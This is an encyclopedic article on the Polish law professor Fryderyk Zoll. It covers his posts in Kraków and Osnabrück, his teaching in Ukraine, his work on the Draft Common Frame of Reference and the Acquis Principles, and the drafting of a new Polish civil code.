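# Fryderyk Zoll: a Polish private law scholar at Kraków and Osnabrück

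## Education, university posts and teaching

Fryderyk Zoll, born in 1970, is a Polish professor of private law at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków and the University of Osnabrück, in north-western Germany. He co-edited the Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR), a set of European model rules published by scholars in 2009, led working groups on a new Polish law of obligations and co-wrote model rules for online platforms. Lawyers read these texts as proposals in finished legal form, since none of them is a statute. They read Zoll in particular because he works between Polish and German law, whose rules on the same question are often worded differently.

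### Some terms of private law

Private law governs relations between people and firms, including contracts, property, inheritance and liability for damage. In Poland and Germany, most of it is in a civil code, a single statute that sets out the field systematically. The German code has been in force since 1900 and the Polish one since 1965.

Zoll has worked most on the law of obligations, the part of the civil code that governs what one particular person can demand of another. Someone who sells a bicycle, for example, owes the buyer the bicycle and can demand the price. Obligations can also arise without an agreement, as when a driver knocks down a garden wall and owes the owner compensation.

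EU law adds a second layer. A directive sets a result that each member state must write into its own law. The result should be the same in Warsaw and Berlin, but the wording and the place in the code usually differ, so a Polish and a German judge may reach the same European rule through quite different statutes. Scholars draft model rules in the form of a statute, with numbered articles, but unlike directives, they bind nobody. A legislator may copy them, the parties to a contract may adopt them, and a court may cite them to support a reading it already finds plausible.

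The last term belongs to the universities. The habilitation is the qualification after the doctorate that Polish and German universities have traditionally required for a professorship. Zoll (2023), in *Recenzja w postępowaniu habilitacyjnym dra Tomasza Szczurowskiego*, a referee's report on another lawyer's application, summarised what Polish law now demands. The candidate needs a doctorate and a body of work that contributes considerably to the discipline, including at least one monograph or a series of connected articles. The candidate must also have done substantial research at more than one institution, ideally abroad. (Zoll himself qualified under older rules.)

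Zoll was unusually frank in that report about what he expects of a legal scholar. The candidate's main work was a 528-page book on the effects of opening court restructuring proceedings for a debtor in difficulty. Zoll found it expert, thorough and useful to practitioners, but an ordeal to read from cover to cover. He considered it a handbook because it did not put forward and test a hypothesis, as a true monograph does. He still recommended awarding the degree because he considered applying the familiar questions of bankruptcy law to a fairly new kind of proceeding a contribution in itself. He also regretted that the candidate had published nothing abroad and had placed most of his articles in two journals, since he thought outsiders could rely fully on peer review only when a scholar published in a range of journals.

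### Degrees and early posts

Zoll studied at the Jagiellonian University and at the universities of Heidelberg and Vienna, according to *Fryderyk Zoll*, the Copernicus Festival's short profile of him as a guest. He later earned a doctorate and a habilitation, but no university record giving the year or subject of either has been found.

Zoll had completed his habilitation by November 2011, when the Jagiellonian University referred to him as "Dr hab.", the title of a habilitated doctor. He probably did not receive the degree in 2006, because the Ministerstwo Nauki i Szkolnictwa Wyższego's list of that year's habilitations, *Wykaz nadanych w 2006 roku stopni doktora habilitowanego* (2009), includes four lawyers from the Jagiellonian law faculty but not Zoll. The list has only late entries for 2003 to 2005, so he could have received it in those years, as well as before 2003 or after 2006.

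The habilitation thesis may have been his book *Klauzule dokumentowe*, on documentary clauses and debt instruments. Its theme would suit a habilitation well, but nothing on record connects it with the degree. Ordinarily a debtor owes money to a particular person, and any written record is only evidence of the debt. In a bearer bond, a documentary clause makes the debtor owe whoever presents the document. A Polish text on gov.pl, the government's website, defends the use of such clauses in electronic documents, provided that a technical system gives the entitled person an equivalent of physical possession, which it calls control.

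According to *Fryderyk Zoll*, his profile at SAKIG, the arbitration court of the Polish Chamber of Commerce, he held a Fulbright fellowship in 2003–2004 at the Columbus School of Law of the Catholic University of America in Washington. He was also a visiting professor at the Christian-Albrechts-Universität in Kiel from 2003 to spring 2005, and in the winter of 2007 he held a visiting post in Mainz in a programme with a focus on Poland. The profile lists banking and administrative law among his fields, alongside civil and European law. The only publication it lists is a 2005 German-language chapter on arbitration in Poland, which he wrote with B. Łyszczarz for a volume on Central Europe well before he held a chair in Germany.

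Catalogue searches for these early writings can be confusing because the professor shares his name with several other people. They include the Roman lawyer Fryderyk Zoll the elder, born in 1834 and the subject of *Fryderyk Zoll (starszy)*; the civil lawyer Fryderyk Zoll (1865–1948); and Fryderyk S. Zoll, who joined a research project on law and literature at Universität Münster in 2020, according to the university's *Fryderyk S. Zoll*. Catalogues often mix up their works. Reading Length's *Fryderyk Zoll* page, for example, lists a study of industrial creativity from 1892, a manual on managing a workforce from 1973 and an introduction to Polish law in German from 2005 under a single author. None of the lawyers named here could have written the 1973 manual, since the professor was three years old and the civil lawyer had been dead for 25 years. University of Münster's *Fryderyk Stanislaw Zoll*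 page also credits the younger Fryderyk S. Zoll with two 2021 books by Reiner Schulze and Fryderyk Zoll, which are much more probably the professor's.

### Kraków and Osnabrück

In Kraków, Zoll belongs to the Chair of Civil Law in the Faculty of Law and Administration. Jagiellonian University's *JU law professors receive honours* (2011) gives his titles as "Dr hab." and "Prof. UJ", which together denote a habilitated scholar whom the university employs as a professor. By April 2023 he signed as "prof. dr hab.", the form for someone who also has the title of professor conferred by the President of Poland, so he must have received that title between the two dates.

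Zoll appears to have been a professor within the Chair of Civil Law at Kraków rather than its head, though he may have headed it at some other time. A Polish *katedra* (chair) is a department in which several professors may work, while a German *Lehrstuhl* normally means one professor with a small staff. *Autoren*, the list of contributors to a 2018 issue of the journal *Osteuropa-Recht*, reflects this difference. It lists a doctoral student from Kraków under the Chair of Civil Law without naming a professor, but three present or former assistants from Osnabrück under a chair that bears Zoll's name. In his 2023 report, Zoll gave the Chair of Civil Law as his affiliation and did not call himself its head.

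Zoll was a professor at Osnabrück by 2017, and in 2018 his chair was called the Chair of European and Polish Private Law and Comparative Law. He still held it in December 2025, when the law faculty advertised for a research assistant to work there in *Wissenschaftliche*n Mitarbeiter*in (m/w/d)* (2025). The job was half-time for three years, with two hours of teaching a week and time to write a doctorate. Ideally, the candidate would know European and international private law, comparative law and a Slavic language such as Czech, Polish, Ukrainian or Russian, which few German private law chairs would ask for.

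The chair is in the university's European Legal Studies Institute (ELSI). Christian von Bar, a professor at Osnabrück since 1981, directed the institute, which he founded in 2003 according to Academia Europaea's *Christian von Bar*. ELSI is separate from the European Law Institute (ELI), a membership organisation of European jurists that drafts and adopts model rules. According to an older description of ELSI on ELI's website, von Bar also chaired the Study Group on a European Civil Code, a network of more than 100 jurists from every EU country whose findings led to the DCFR.

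The same description sets out the institute's method, which matters for everything Zoll later drafted. The researcher starts from a practical problem and asks how each legal system solves it, leaving the doctrinal labels for later. Differences that look deep are often disagreements about how to reach a result that everyone wants. In the bicycle example, German law treats the contract of sale and the transfer of ownership as two transactions, while under the Polish code the sale of a particular bicycle normally passes ownership by itself. Yet a buyer who has paid and ridden home owns the bicycle in both countries. The approach has a weakness, since the two constructions lead to different results in harder cases, for instance when the contract turns out to be void after the buyer has resold the goods.

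In September 2010 the European Legal Studies Institute (ELSI) held a conference in Osnabrück on German and Polish law, under the patronage of both countries' justice ministers and the Polish bar. In its call for papers, *Deutschland und Polen in der europäischen Rechtsgemeinschaft* (2010), the institute invited contributions on how the two states had written contract directives into their law, on security for loans and on divorce. It also asked whether Poland's reform of inheritance law suggested that Germany needed one too, though German lawyers more often ask that sort of question about Polish law than about their own.

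ELSI has since moved towards technology, with a new master's degree in European technology law. Its entry in a directory of degree courses, *University of Osnabrück*, describes it as a centre for EU law and digitalisation that drafts model rules and advises institutions and companies, in a law school of 19 professors and about 2,000 students. Zoll also works on platforms and digital contracts, but he has continued his older comparative work. A publication list at the University of Warsaw includes a 2023 volume on Polish and German inheritance law, which he edited with B. Kucia, E. Macierzyńska-Franaszczyk and E. Rott-Pietrzyk. It covers how far contracts can shape the position of heirs and the prospects of bringing the two systems closer.

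### *Osteuropa-Recht*

Two contributors to the inheritance volume had written on the subject six years earlier in *Osteuropa-Recht*, a journal that Zoll co-edits. The German Association for East European Studies commissions the quarterly, which covers legal developments in Central and Eastern Europe and the post-Soviet states. Its second issue of 2017 (Osteuropa Recht, 2017) lists Zoll as one of six editors, with "Osnabrück und Krakau" after his name, and as a member of the editorial team.

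That issue was about Polish civil law. Elwira Macierzyńska-Franaszczyk explained Poland's new limits on an heir's liability for the deceased's debts. Wojciech Bańczyk asked whether freedom of contract in Polish law lets a party arrange for a third person to receive something on that party's death, as the German code expressly allows. Other articles dealt with trade in personal data under Polish contract law and with contractual penalties in review websites' terms as a means of compensation for unlawful reviews. A German lawyer who didn't read Polish would have had trouble finding any of this elsewhere. The journal also published junior scholars from Zoll's circle. Contributors to the 2018 issue included scholars from his Osnabrück chair, the Kraków faculty and the economic university in Ternopil, in western Ukraine.

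### Teaching law in Ukraine

In a February 2026 interview with Radio Kraków, Zoll recalled that the Jagiellonian University had set up a School of Polish and European Law in Ternopil around 2000 and another in Lviv more than 15 years before the interview. Ukrainian students learned Polish and attended lectures in it. A School of Ukrainian Law opened in Kraków in parallel, and students and teachers travelled in both directions. Zoll considered it a particular achievement that this happened while the two countries were quarrelling over their history. Poland was still outside the EU when the Ternopil school began, and the talk of a common European future concerned both countries.

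On 30 October 2011 the Ternopil National Economic University gave Zoll an honorary doctorate, which is why "Dr. h.c. (Ternopil)" stands beside his name in German publications. The Jagiellonian University's notice gives no reason for the honour, but it was probably for his decade of teaching in the city.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the work. Zoll said that the Jagiellonian University took in Ukrainian professors from the first days and agreed to let the university in Ternopil run its academic year in Kraków if necessary. Ternopil never needed to do so, because Ukrainian universities kept operating, including in the east of the country. Together with Osnabrück, the Kraków lawyers have since supported work on transparency, fighting corruption and integration with the EU. Zoll acknowledged that corruption was a serious problem in Ukraine and said he knew of no country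 at war without one. War restricts public access to information and brings in emergency procedures, and both weaken the checks on those who spend public money.

The project Zoll was proudest of is a law library in Ternopil. Publishers from several countries, including Poland and Britain, and the European Law Institute helped build its collection of books and databases, which people can use to research EU law and prepare for accession. He argued that a candidate country has to negotiate over a very large body of EU law and rebuild its institutions to apply it, and that the success of both depends on the quality of the people who do it. He also argued that the EU needs well-prepared negotiating partners. Zoll was convinced that former students of the schools, many of whom took part in Ukraine's democratic upheavals, already influence how the state develops and will continue to do so. This is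 his own judgment, based on a quarter of a century of knowing them as their teacher, and he gave no figures for how many graduates went into ministries, courts or negotiating teams.

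## Drafting common rules of European contract law

Lawyers call the EU law already in force the acquis. Its contract rules, which Ukraine would have to adopt with the rest, developed piecemeal. The European Community passed a directive on doorstep selling in 1985, and others followed on package travel, unfair terms, timeshare, distance selling and consumer sales. Each had its own definitions, exceptions and time limits, even where the consumer's position was much the same. For example, the deadline to cancel a purchase after a salesman's visit differed from the deadline after a telephone order.

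The directives also left many of their terms undefined. The classic example, according to von Bar, Clive and colleagues (2009) in *Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law*, is a case about a spoiled package holiday. The directive entitled the customer to compensation for damage, but Austrian law did not count lost enjoyment as damage. In 2002 the Court of Justice ruled that "damage" had its own European meaning, which included such losses. By then, national legislators had been working with the directive for more than a decade.

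Poland had to absorb all this in a few years. According to Rajski (2008), in *European Initiatives and Reform of Civil Law in Poland*, it put the directives' rules on product liability, commercial agents and unfair terms in the civil code, but passed a separate act for each of doorstep selling, timeshare and consumer sales between 2000 and 2002. Rajski thought that scattering the new rules made them harder to fit with the rest of civil law and weakened their effect in the courts.

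The European Commission (2001) invited discussion on whether to leave matters to the market, promote non-binding common principles, tidy up the existing directives or adopt a new instrument. In 2003 it settled on a Common Frame of Reference, a set of principles, definitions and model rules for people who draft EU law. Mańko, in *Unification of Private Law in Europe and Polish Legal Culture*, points out that the Commission presented it as a toolbox and never openly as the basis of a European civil code. This ambiguity lasted until the end of the project.

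### The view from Poland

Zoll took up the question in *The future of European contract law* (2006), a six-page article in the journal *ERA Forum*, first published in 2005. He approached it through Poland's experience of unifying its law. In 1918 different regions of the new state were under Austrian, German or Russian law, and the former Duchy of Warsaw was under French law. A commission founded the next year compared foreign codes and produced a single code of obligations in 1933. Zoll draws on that commission's work, the Principles of European Contract Law (PECL), which an international group under the Danish professor Ole Lando had drafted from 1982, the holiday case and the planned Common Frame of Reference.

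The comparison with the Polish commission suggests that Zoll saw drafting common European rules as something lawyers had already done on a smaller scale. The comparison is fair for the drafting, since in both cases scholars from several traditions looked for solutions they could all accept. Unlike the European drafters, though, the Polish commission worked for a state that wanted one law and could enact it.

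### From directives to a common rule

By 2005 Zoll was helping to draft common rules of European contract law. The Acquis Group, founded in 2002 and coordinated by Hans Schulte-Nölke of Osnabrück, brought together more than 50 scholars. According to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, where one of its leading members taught, the group set out to turn scattered directives, regulations and judgments into a restatement, an orderly account of existing law. It published the results as the Acquis Principles, with a first volume in 2007 and a second in 2009.

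Von Bar and colleagues describe how a drafting team took one topic, surveyed the existing EU law on it and wrote a first set of rules with comments. A Redaction Committee and a Terminology Group then made the teams' drafts fit together. The full group met twice a year and debated every rule several times before adopting it. Some drafts, including those on unfair terms and withdrawal, also went to meetings with outside interest groups, whose comments informed a second round of drafting.

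The main difficulty was deciding when a special rule could become a general one. Under the 1999 directive on consumer sales, a seller of goods was responsible for public statements about them, such as advertisements, unless (among other exceptions) the statement could not have influenced the consumer's decision. In Article 4:105 of the *Text of the Acquis Principles*, the Acquis Group extended this rule to services and to customers who are not consumers, so that any business is bound by its public statements about its goods or services.

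Grigoleit and Tomasic (2012) explain in *Acquis Principles* that the group often justified such steps by drawing on texts outside EU law. If the UN convention on international sales or the PECL had a similar rule, the group could argue that the rule expressed something wider than consumer protection. EU law offered almost nothing to generalise on some subjects, such as offer and acceptance, so the group borrowed articles from the parallel draft of the DCFR and marked them as "grey rules".

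Zoll sat on the eight-member Redaction Committee and in three drafting teams. One dealt with performance, remedies and non-performance, which means any failure to do what an obligation requires, including late or defective performance. Another dealt with electronic commerce, including the rule that a business taking orders online must let customers find and correct typing errors before they place an order. The third wrote the rules against discrimination. Under these rules, a person can claim compensation if a landlord refuses to rent them a publicly advertised flat because of their sex, race or ethnic origin. The applicant only has to establish facts that point to discrimination, and the landlord must then prove that there was none.

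### A worked example: the right to withdraw

Rights of withdrawal show what the group was up against. They let a consumer back out of a contract within a set time without giving a reason, because a salesman at the door leaves little room for thought and a catalogue does not let the buyer handle the goods. The three older directives and the Acquis Principles set these periods:

| Rules | Ordinary period | If the business never gives the required information |
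|---|---|---|
| Doorstep directive (1985) | At least 7 days from notice of the right | No end date in the directive |
| Distance selling directive (1997) | At least 7 working days, for goods from delivery | 3 months |
| Timeshare directive (1994) | 10 calendar days from signature | 3 months and 10 days |
| Acquis Principles, Article 5:103 | 14 days from contract and notice, and for goods at least 14 days from delivery | 1 year from the contract |

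The words "at least" added to the problem by letting member states allow more time. Poland gave doorstep and distance customers ten days and Germany two weeks, so a firm selling in both countries needed two sets of forms.

Suppose a consumer buys a vacuum cleaner from a visiting salesman on 1 March, learns that day of the right to withdraw, and receives the machine on 10 March. Under the 1985 minimum, the right ends on 8 March, before the machine arrives. If the consumer had ordered it by telephone, the minimum period would run from delivery and end between 19 and 21 March, depending on the weekends. Under Article 5:103, the last day is 24 March in both cases, and a notice of withdrawal posted that day is in time.

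A 2002 directive on selling financial services at a distance already used the 14-day period. The one-year limit, however, departed from the Court of Justice's *Heininger* judgment of 2001, which had held that national law could not end a doorstep customer's right to withdraw after a year if the business had never mentioned that right. Under the Acquis Group's rule, the right ended after a year even in that case. Grigoleit and Tomasic count this among the very few corrections that the group made to existing law.

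A doorstep customer whom the seller had kept in the dark therefore lost something under the new rule, while a distance buyer in the same position gained about nine months. No comparison of the old periods produces that result. The drafters had to decide how long a business should live with the risk of a late withdrawal, and a year seemed reasonable to them. (The draft came from a team to which Zoll did not belong, though it passed through his committee.)

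### How the DCFR came together

The Study Group on a European Civil Code had started in 1998 from national laws instead. Its teams compared these laws topic by topic and built on the PECL. Small councils of experts criticised the drafts, and a Co-ordinating Group with members from each country settled the text in week-long meetings, by majority vote when members could not agree. Rajski was the Polish member of the Co-ordinating Group, while Zoll came to the DCFR through the Acquis Group.

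The two groups joined a common research network in 2005. The following year they set up a Compilation and Redaction Team of 12 professors, including Zoll, to merge the drafts. Much of this work concerned vocabulary. The PECL used "contract" for both the parties' agreement and the resulting relationship, whereas in the DCFR the parties conclude a contract and then perform obligations. The team also avoided words such as "tort" and "rescission", which have associations specific to one legal system and translate badly into others.

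The Acquis Group's material went into this framework article by article. Book II of the DCFR has the 14-day period and the one-year limit. On the Acquis Group's recommendation, the drafters also added rules on interest for late payment in commercial contracts. Another new article clarifies that a seller who replaces a defective washing machine has both the right and the duty to take the old one back, which the Acquis Principles also cover.

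The finished text has ten books. Book I explains how to use the rest. Books II and III contain the general rules on contracts and obligations, and Book IV deals with particular contracts such as sale, lease and services. Books V to VII cover obligations that arise without a contract, for instance when someone causes damage or receives money by mistake. The last three books cover ownership of goods, security rights over them and trusts. The drafters left out family law, inheritance, employment, land and company law. They published an interim edition in 2008, revised it after public comment and issued the final outline edition in 2009.

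As a co-editor, Zoll helped decide how the parts of the DCFR should fit together, but nobody has publicly attributed particular articles to him. The title page lists von Bar, Eric Clive and Schulte-Nölke as the main editors, followed by eight others, with Zoll last. Von Bar and colleagues credit Clive with most of the drafting and editing in the later stages, and the introduction bears the names of von Bar, Clive, Schulte-Nölke and Hugh Beale. The team ran short of time and could not check the three books on property as thoroughly as the others.

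### A code with room for new directives

Zoll's thinking is easier to identify in the essay he wrote with Schulte-Nölke to open the Acquis Group's *Principles of the Existing EC Contract Law (Acquis Principles)* (2009). The essay's title lists the structure, values and possible political use of the Principles. Three years later, Zoll returned to the essay's central problem in *Die Arbeiten am neuen polnischen Zivilgesetzbuch*. A modern code has two tasks that in theory exclude each other. It must hold the law together as a coherent system, yet be open enough to take in new directives without distorting them or letting the national system fall apart.

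Zoll regarded this as a practical difficulty because every rule in a tightly built code interacts with many others. A legislator may therefore copy a directive faithfully and still produce a result that EU law forbids. He did not think it was a coincidence that the Court of Justice had objected to a fair number of German solutions, despite Germany's competent scholars and careful legislation.

The 2009 volume shows one solution. Since 2007 the Acquis Group had divided its chapters, where necessary, into general provisions and provisions for particular situations, which it marked with letters. The 14-day period is in the general provisions, while the right to withdraw from a timeshare contract is in Part C. If the EU changes its timeshare rules, a drafter can rewrite Part C without changing the rest. The volume also has numbered placeholders for rules the group had not yet written, including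 two on consumer credit.

The group planned an opening part on values that would set out freedom of contract and the binding force of agreements alongside consumer protection, and show where they conflict. It had not published that part in a coherent form when Grigoleit and Tomasic wrote. The lettered parts show where a new rule should go but include no test for which rules deserve to be general, the issue that most of the criticism concerned.

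### The critics and the drafters' reply

Several German and Austrian law professors, notably Nils Jansen and Reinhard Zimmermann, attacked the project almost as soon as it appeared. In *Restating the Acquis Communautaire* (2008), Jansen and Zimmermann argued that the Acquis Principles were more than a restatement of existing law. Grigoleit and Tomasic set out the reasons in detail, writing that EU contract law consists mostly of fragmentary rules about consumers and offers a lopsided basis for general rules. Grigoleit had himself belonged to the Acquis Group and one of its drafting teams.

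Grigoleit and Tomasic's main example is Article 2:201, which requires each party, before a contract, to give the other whatever information about the goods or services the other can reasonably expect. The group derived this duty from the directive on consumer sales, under which goods must match what the seller has stated about them. Because the UN sales convention has a similar test for sales between businesses, the group extended the duty to everyone. Grigoleit and Tomasic objected that in most national laws contracting parties look after their own interests and duties to inform are the exception. They argued that a company that regretted a deal could now search for something the other side had failed to mention.

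The critics have the stronger argument on this article. A duty to stand by one's statements does not imply a duty to make them, and adding the second duty is a choice about how much negotiating parties owe each other. The group explains its reasoning in its comments, but a reader who sees only the article, under the heading of existing EU law, could easily miss that a choice was made.

Two further criticisms concern areas where Zoll had worked. The first is that the broad rule on the measure of damages has little basis in EU legislation, yet the group did not mark it as a grey rule. Grigoleit and Tomasic also doubted that rules against discrimination do much good in contract law, because dishonest parties can evade them while honest ones face a greater risk of being sued. They cited no evidence for this, and the shift in the burden of proof is meant to make evasion harder.

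In *Revision des Verbraucher-acquis*, Eidenmüller, Faust and colleagues (2011) also found the DCFR "largely uncritical" of existing consumer law, although the Commission had started the process in order to revise it. They objected, for instance, that nobody had asked whether all the information duties help consumers.

Von Bar and colleagues replied that the value of information duties and the special position of consumers are politically sensitive questions, which academic lawyers should not reopen. They took the EU's policies as given and proposed a more coherent way of carrying them out. They also stressed that no political body had approved any of the rules, that legislators could take some parts and leave others, and that they had extended consumer rules to other people in only a very few cases. They left politicians to decide whether courts should review every term that a business supplies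 to a consumer or only those that the two have not individually negotiated, and marked this open question with square brackets in the text.

In *System and Principles of EC Contract Law*, Riesenhuber tested the charge that the acquis is incoherent by examining the rights of withdrawal. He concluded that the many separate rules could well be understood as parts of a system. If he is right, the acquis is more usable for drafting common rules than the critics thought, at least on withdrawal, where it has the most rules. His finding helps little with subjects such as damages, on which EU law has far fewer rules.

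Schulte-Nölke summed up the defence as the claim that the drafters were restating law rather than codifying it. Jansen and Zimmermann (2010), in *A European Civil Code in All but Name*, replied by quoting the drafters. Von Bar, Lando and a colleague had written in 2002 that merely reflecting existing rules was not feasible because national laws differ so much, and von Bar later saw no reason not to call the Common Frame of Reference a code. Martijn Hesselink, a member of the Study Group's Co-ordinating Group, considered the neutral name a clever trick.

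Hesselink's *If you don't like our principles we have others* also challenged the essay on freedom, security, justice and efficiency that the drafters had added to the final edition. The drafters admit there that the four principles conflict. If so, almost every rule in the book strikes a balance between them, and deferring to the EU's existing policies settles only some of those balances. The drafters' modesty is a good answer to the charge that they changed too little, but not to the charge that they generalised too much.

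### The Common European Sales Law

The drafters hoped that the DCFR would be more than a toolbox, and wrote it so that it could also become an optional instrument, a set of rules that the parties to a contract choose in place of a national law. In 2010 the Commission appointed an Expert Group, which presented a draft in May 2011. Grigoleit and Tomasic found that this draft kept most of the rules that the DCFR and the Acquis Principles had taken from EU law, much as Eidenmüller and colleagues had feared.

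Article 4:105 of the Acquis Principles took from the 1999 directive an exception for public statements by which the buyer "could not have been influenced". BEUC (2011), the European consumer organisation, complained that the Expert Group had kept this phrase, which it feared would help traders to escape their promises. It wanted "was not influenced" instead. That seems the wrong way round, because it is harder to show that an advertisement could not have swayed a buyer than that it did not.

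In October 2011 the Commission proposed a regulation on a Common European Sales Law, which sellers and buyers in different member states could have chosen to govern contracts for goods and digital content. It would have covered consumer sales, and sales between businesses if at least one of them was small or medium-sized. The next year Zoll edited a German volume on the proposal, *Der Entwurf für ein optionales europäisches Kaufrecht*, with Schulte-Nölke, Reiner Schulze and Nils Jansen. Jansen's involvement is surprising because he had been on the other side of the dispute over the Acquis Principles, and it suggests that the two sides could still work together.

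The European Parliament backed an amended version of the proposal, limited to distance sales, in February 2014, but member states resisted it. In December 2014 the Commission announced that it would withdraw and replace the text. Two directives, on the sale of goods and on digital content, were adopted in its place in 2019. They bind every trader who sells to consumers, so they did not keep the proposal's idea of an optional European contract law.

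### What legislators and courts took over

Later legislation comes closest to the Acquis Principles on the right of withdrawal, where the rules are almost the same. *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) replaced the doorstep and distance selling directives with a single set of rules. Consumers now have 14 days to withdraw from either kind of contract. If the business does not tell them of this right, the right ends 12 months after the ordinary period would have run out.

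Scholars disagree about whether the legislator took it from there. Jansen and Zimmermann believed that the Commission had drafted its 2008 proposal for this directive quite independently of both academic texts. Grigoleit and Tomasic thought that the Acquis Principles appeared to have influenced the articles on withdrawal. Von Bar and colleagues claimed only that the basic ideas were similar. The number alone is weak evidence, since the 2002 directive on financial services already had it. Any influence more likely came through the Commission's own review of eight consumer directives, in which members of the Acquis Group took part. The directive did not include the broad duty to inform that had so alarmed the critics.

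Courts have used the DCFR mostly as supporting authority. Verica Trstenjak cited it in opinions she wrote as an Advocate General advising the Court of Justice on how to decide cases, and Sweden's Supreme Court has cited it in several judgments. Trstenjak and the Swedish Supreme Court judge Torgny Håstad had both belonged to the Study Group's Co-ordinating Group until December 2006. National legislators could borrow from the DCFR more freely than judges could, and Poland's codifiers had the draft by 2008.

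## Work on a new Polish civil code

Those codifiers belonged to the Codification Commission for civil law (Komisja Kodyfikacyjna Prawa Cywilnego), a body of scholars and practitioners at the Polish Ministry of Justice. The Commission had been drafting a complete new civil code since 2006. Zoll led working groups for it, became a member in 2011 and described the work in *Osteuropa-Recht* in 2012. Despite his involvement, he saw no urgent need to replace the code of 1964, thought the Commission might have started in the wrong place, and was glad that the new code would take much longer than planned.

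### Why replace a code that works?

By 2012 Lithuania, Russia, Ukraine and Romania had new civil codes, and the Czech Republic had just passed one, while Poland still used a code from the communist period. In Zoll's view, Poland had not replaced its code because it was much less communist than its date suggests. Some of its drafters had sat on the pre-war commission and were unwilling to discard that commission's work, so they kept large parts of the 1933 code of obligations. They published no reasons for their draft, and Zoll thought it very likely that they had refused to disclose them. The rules for the socialist economy were separate from the rest, perhaps by design, and the legislature easily removed them in 1990.

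In 2006 the Legislative Council, which advises the prime minister, said that the existing code was largely outdated and that a new one was urgently needed. The Commission quoted this judgment with approval in the introduction to its first draft, *Księga pierwsza Kodeksu cywilnego* (2008).

Zoll went through the code book by book and found a weaker case for a new one. The law of obligations, his own field, had aged least. Inheritance law needed reform most, because the drafters of 1964 had simplified it for a society in which people had little to leave. In property law he wanted to replace perpetual usufruct, a long-term right to use public land, with a building right on the German model, though he still saw some use in the old right.

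Many supporters of a new code also wanted to return family law to the civil code, after Poland had put it in a separate code on the Soviet model. Zoll dismissed this as symbolic, since Polish lawyers had always treated family law as part of civil law. He also saw some merit in the separation, because a judge who decides where a child will live has far more discretion than one who decides whether a buyer owes the price, and such a difference in method can justify a separate statute.

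For Zoll, the best reason for a new code was the layout of the old one. The 1964 code has a Pandectist structure, which means that a general part with abstract common rules comes before the special books. The rules on a single purchase are therefore in several places: the general part deals with mistakes and capacity, the book on obligations with performance, and a later chapter of that book with sale. A directive on doorstep selling cuts across all of them. If the legislator keeps the directive together, it does not fit the layout, and dividing it up invites the clashes with other rules that worried Zoll. He wrote that pure chance decided whether a European rule ended up in the Polish code or in a separate act. (The growth of services and the digital economy were further reasons.)

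The argument shows that European directives fit awkwardly into a Pandectist code, but not that Poland needed a new code. A legislator can also put the rules in separate statutes and leave the code largely unchanged. Poland largely did this in 2014, when it put the new European rules on information and withdrawal into an act on consumer rights.

### The Green Book and the general part

The Commission, chaired by Zbigniew Radwański, set out its plans in 2006 in a 601-page Green Book, *Zielona Księga. Optymalna wizja Kodeksu cywilnego Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej*. Radwański explains in it that members, outside academics and practising lawyers had discussed its contents in working groups, with help from Dutch experts. The Commission had also studied large parts of the Dutch civil code of 1992. It proposed to include family and consumer law, keep the Pandectist structure and otherwise stay as close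 as possible to the existing code. It expected the work to take two or three years.

Zoll found this somewhat disappointing. He understood the fear of replacing a good code with a worse one, but saw no coherent idea of what a code for the new century should look like. If so little was to change, he thought, a comprehensive amendment would be enough. The Commission argued in its 2008 introduction that fragmentary amendments were damaging the code's coherence and that only a new code could incorporate European models without such damage. That is a good argument against many small amendments, but Zoll had a single comprehensive amendment in mind.

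The Commission began with the general part, the first book of the code, which Zoll thought was possibly a mistake. A general part collects the rules that all the other books share, and drafters discover which rules those are only by writing the other books. For example, rules on unfair contract terms seem to belong with obligations but matter well beyond them, and the 2008 draft left open where to put them. The Commission later planned to put the review of a term's content in the general part and the question of whether the term had become part of the contract in the book on obligations.

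Zoll judged the published text harshly. He thought it brought little innovation, was less elegantly written than the existing code, and could not be checked against books of the code that had not been written. The drafters did make some real changes. They moved the rules on concluding contracts to the book on obligations, abolished partial legal incapacitation, and revised the rules on mistake, fraud and threats along the lines of the DCFR. One article listed 19 kinds of legally protected goods, including animals, circuit layouts and energy, but defined none of them.

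Supreme Court judges criticised the draft more strongly than Zoll did. At a meeting in the court's Civil Chamber, they called on the Commission to stop work on the code because they considered the general part so poor. A legal journal published their statement in 2010, and Radwański replied there a few months later. The work continued, and Tadeusz Ereciński, the president of the Civil Chamber, led it from February 2011. Zoll seems to have been more troubled that, apart from a few articles, the draft prompted no broad academic debate. He wrote of a "sleeping" phase in Polish legal scholarship.

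He then joined a five-member team under Piotr Machnikowski that revised the text. Their version, the Commission's *Kodeks cywilny. Księga I. Część ogólna*, dropped the list of goods and several definitions because the Commission thought a code should regulate relations between people rather than teach legal concepts. It also dropped a plan to extend consumer protection to small firms, because the Commission could not estimate the cost and saw no convincing reason to give them, for instance, a consumer's right to withdraw. It replaced the communist-era test for abuse of a right, the "principles of social coexistence", with good morals.

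In their introduction, the drafters accepted that a general part has to depend on the special books, as Zoll had argued. They also noted that the opening provisions were closer to existing law than the 2008 version. This improved the provisions but hardly strengthened the case for a new code.

### One concept of non-performance

The Commission was bolder on obligations. It asked a group led by Jerzy Pisuliński and Zoll, and based mainly at the Jagiellonian University, to draft the rules on performance and breach. The group published its draft in 2009 with a long comparative explanation, edited by their Kraków colleague Marlena Pecyna. Zoll considered the existing law too inflexible because it sorts breaches into impossibility, delay and defects. It also has a general clause on damages, but he thought this was often not enough.

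Suppose a bakery orders an oven from a manufacturer for delivery on 1 June. The oven arrives on 15 June with a faulty thermostat and stands idle for another week until the manufacturer repairs it.

Under the 1964 code, different rules govern the bakery's two complaints. The rules on delay cover the first fortnight, and the bakery can claim its losses unless the manufacturer shows that it was not responsible for the late delivery. Before delivery, the bakery could also have set a final deadline and withdrawn from the contract once it had passed. The thermostat falls under the seller's warranty for defects, which applies even if the manufacturer did nothing wrong. The bakery can demand repair, replacement, a lower price or its money back, though the manufacturer can normally avoid the last two by fixing the oven promptly. Because it is a business, the bakery loses these rights if it fails to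 inspect the oven and report the fault in time. To recover the sales it lost in the idle week, it must rely on the general clause on damages. If it had bought one particular used oven and a fire had destroyed it before delivery, the rules on impossibility would have applied instead.

The 2009 draft treats both late delivery and the faulty thermostat as non-performance, and absorbs the separate warranty into the general system. The bakery, which lost three weeks, therefore has a single breach of contract and one set of remedies. The draft's models included the DCFR, the Acquis Principles and the UN sales convention. Under the DCFR, a creditor can demand performance, withhold payment, terminate the contract, reduce the price or claim damages.

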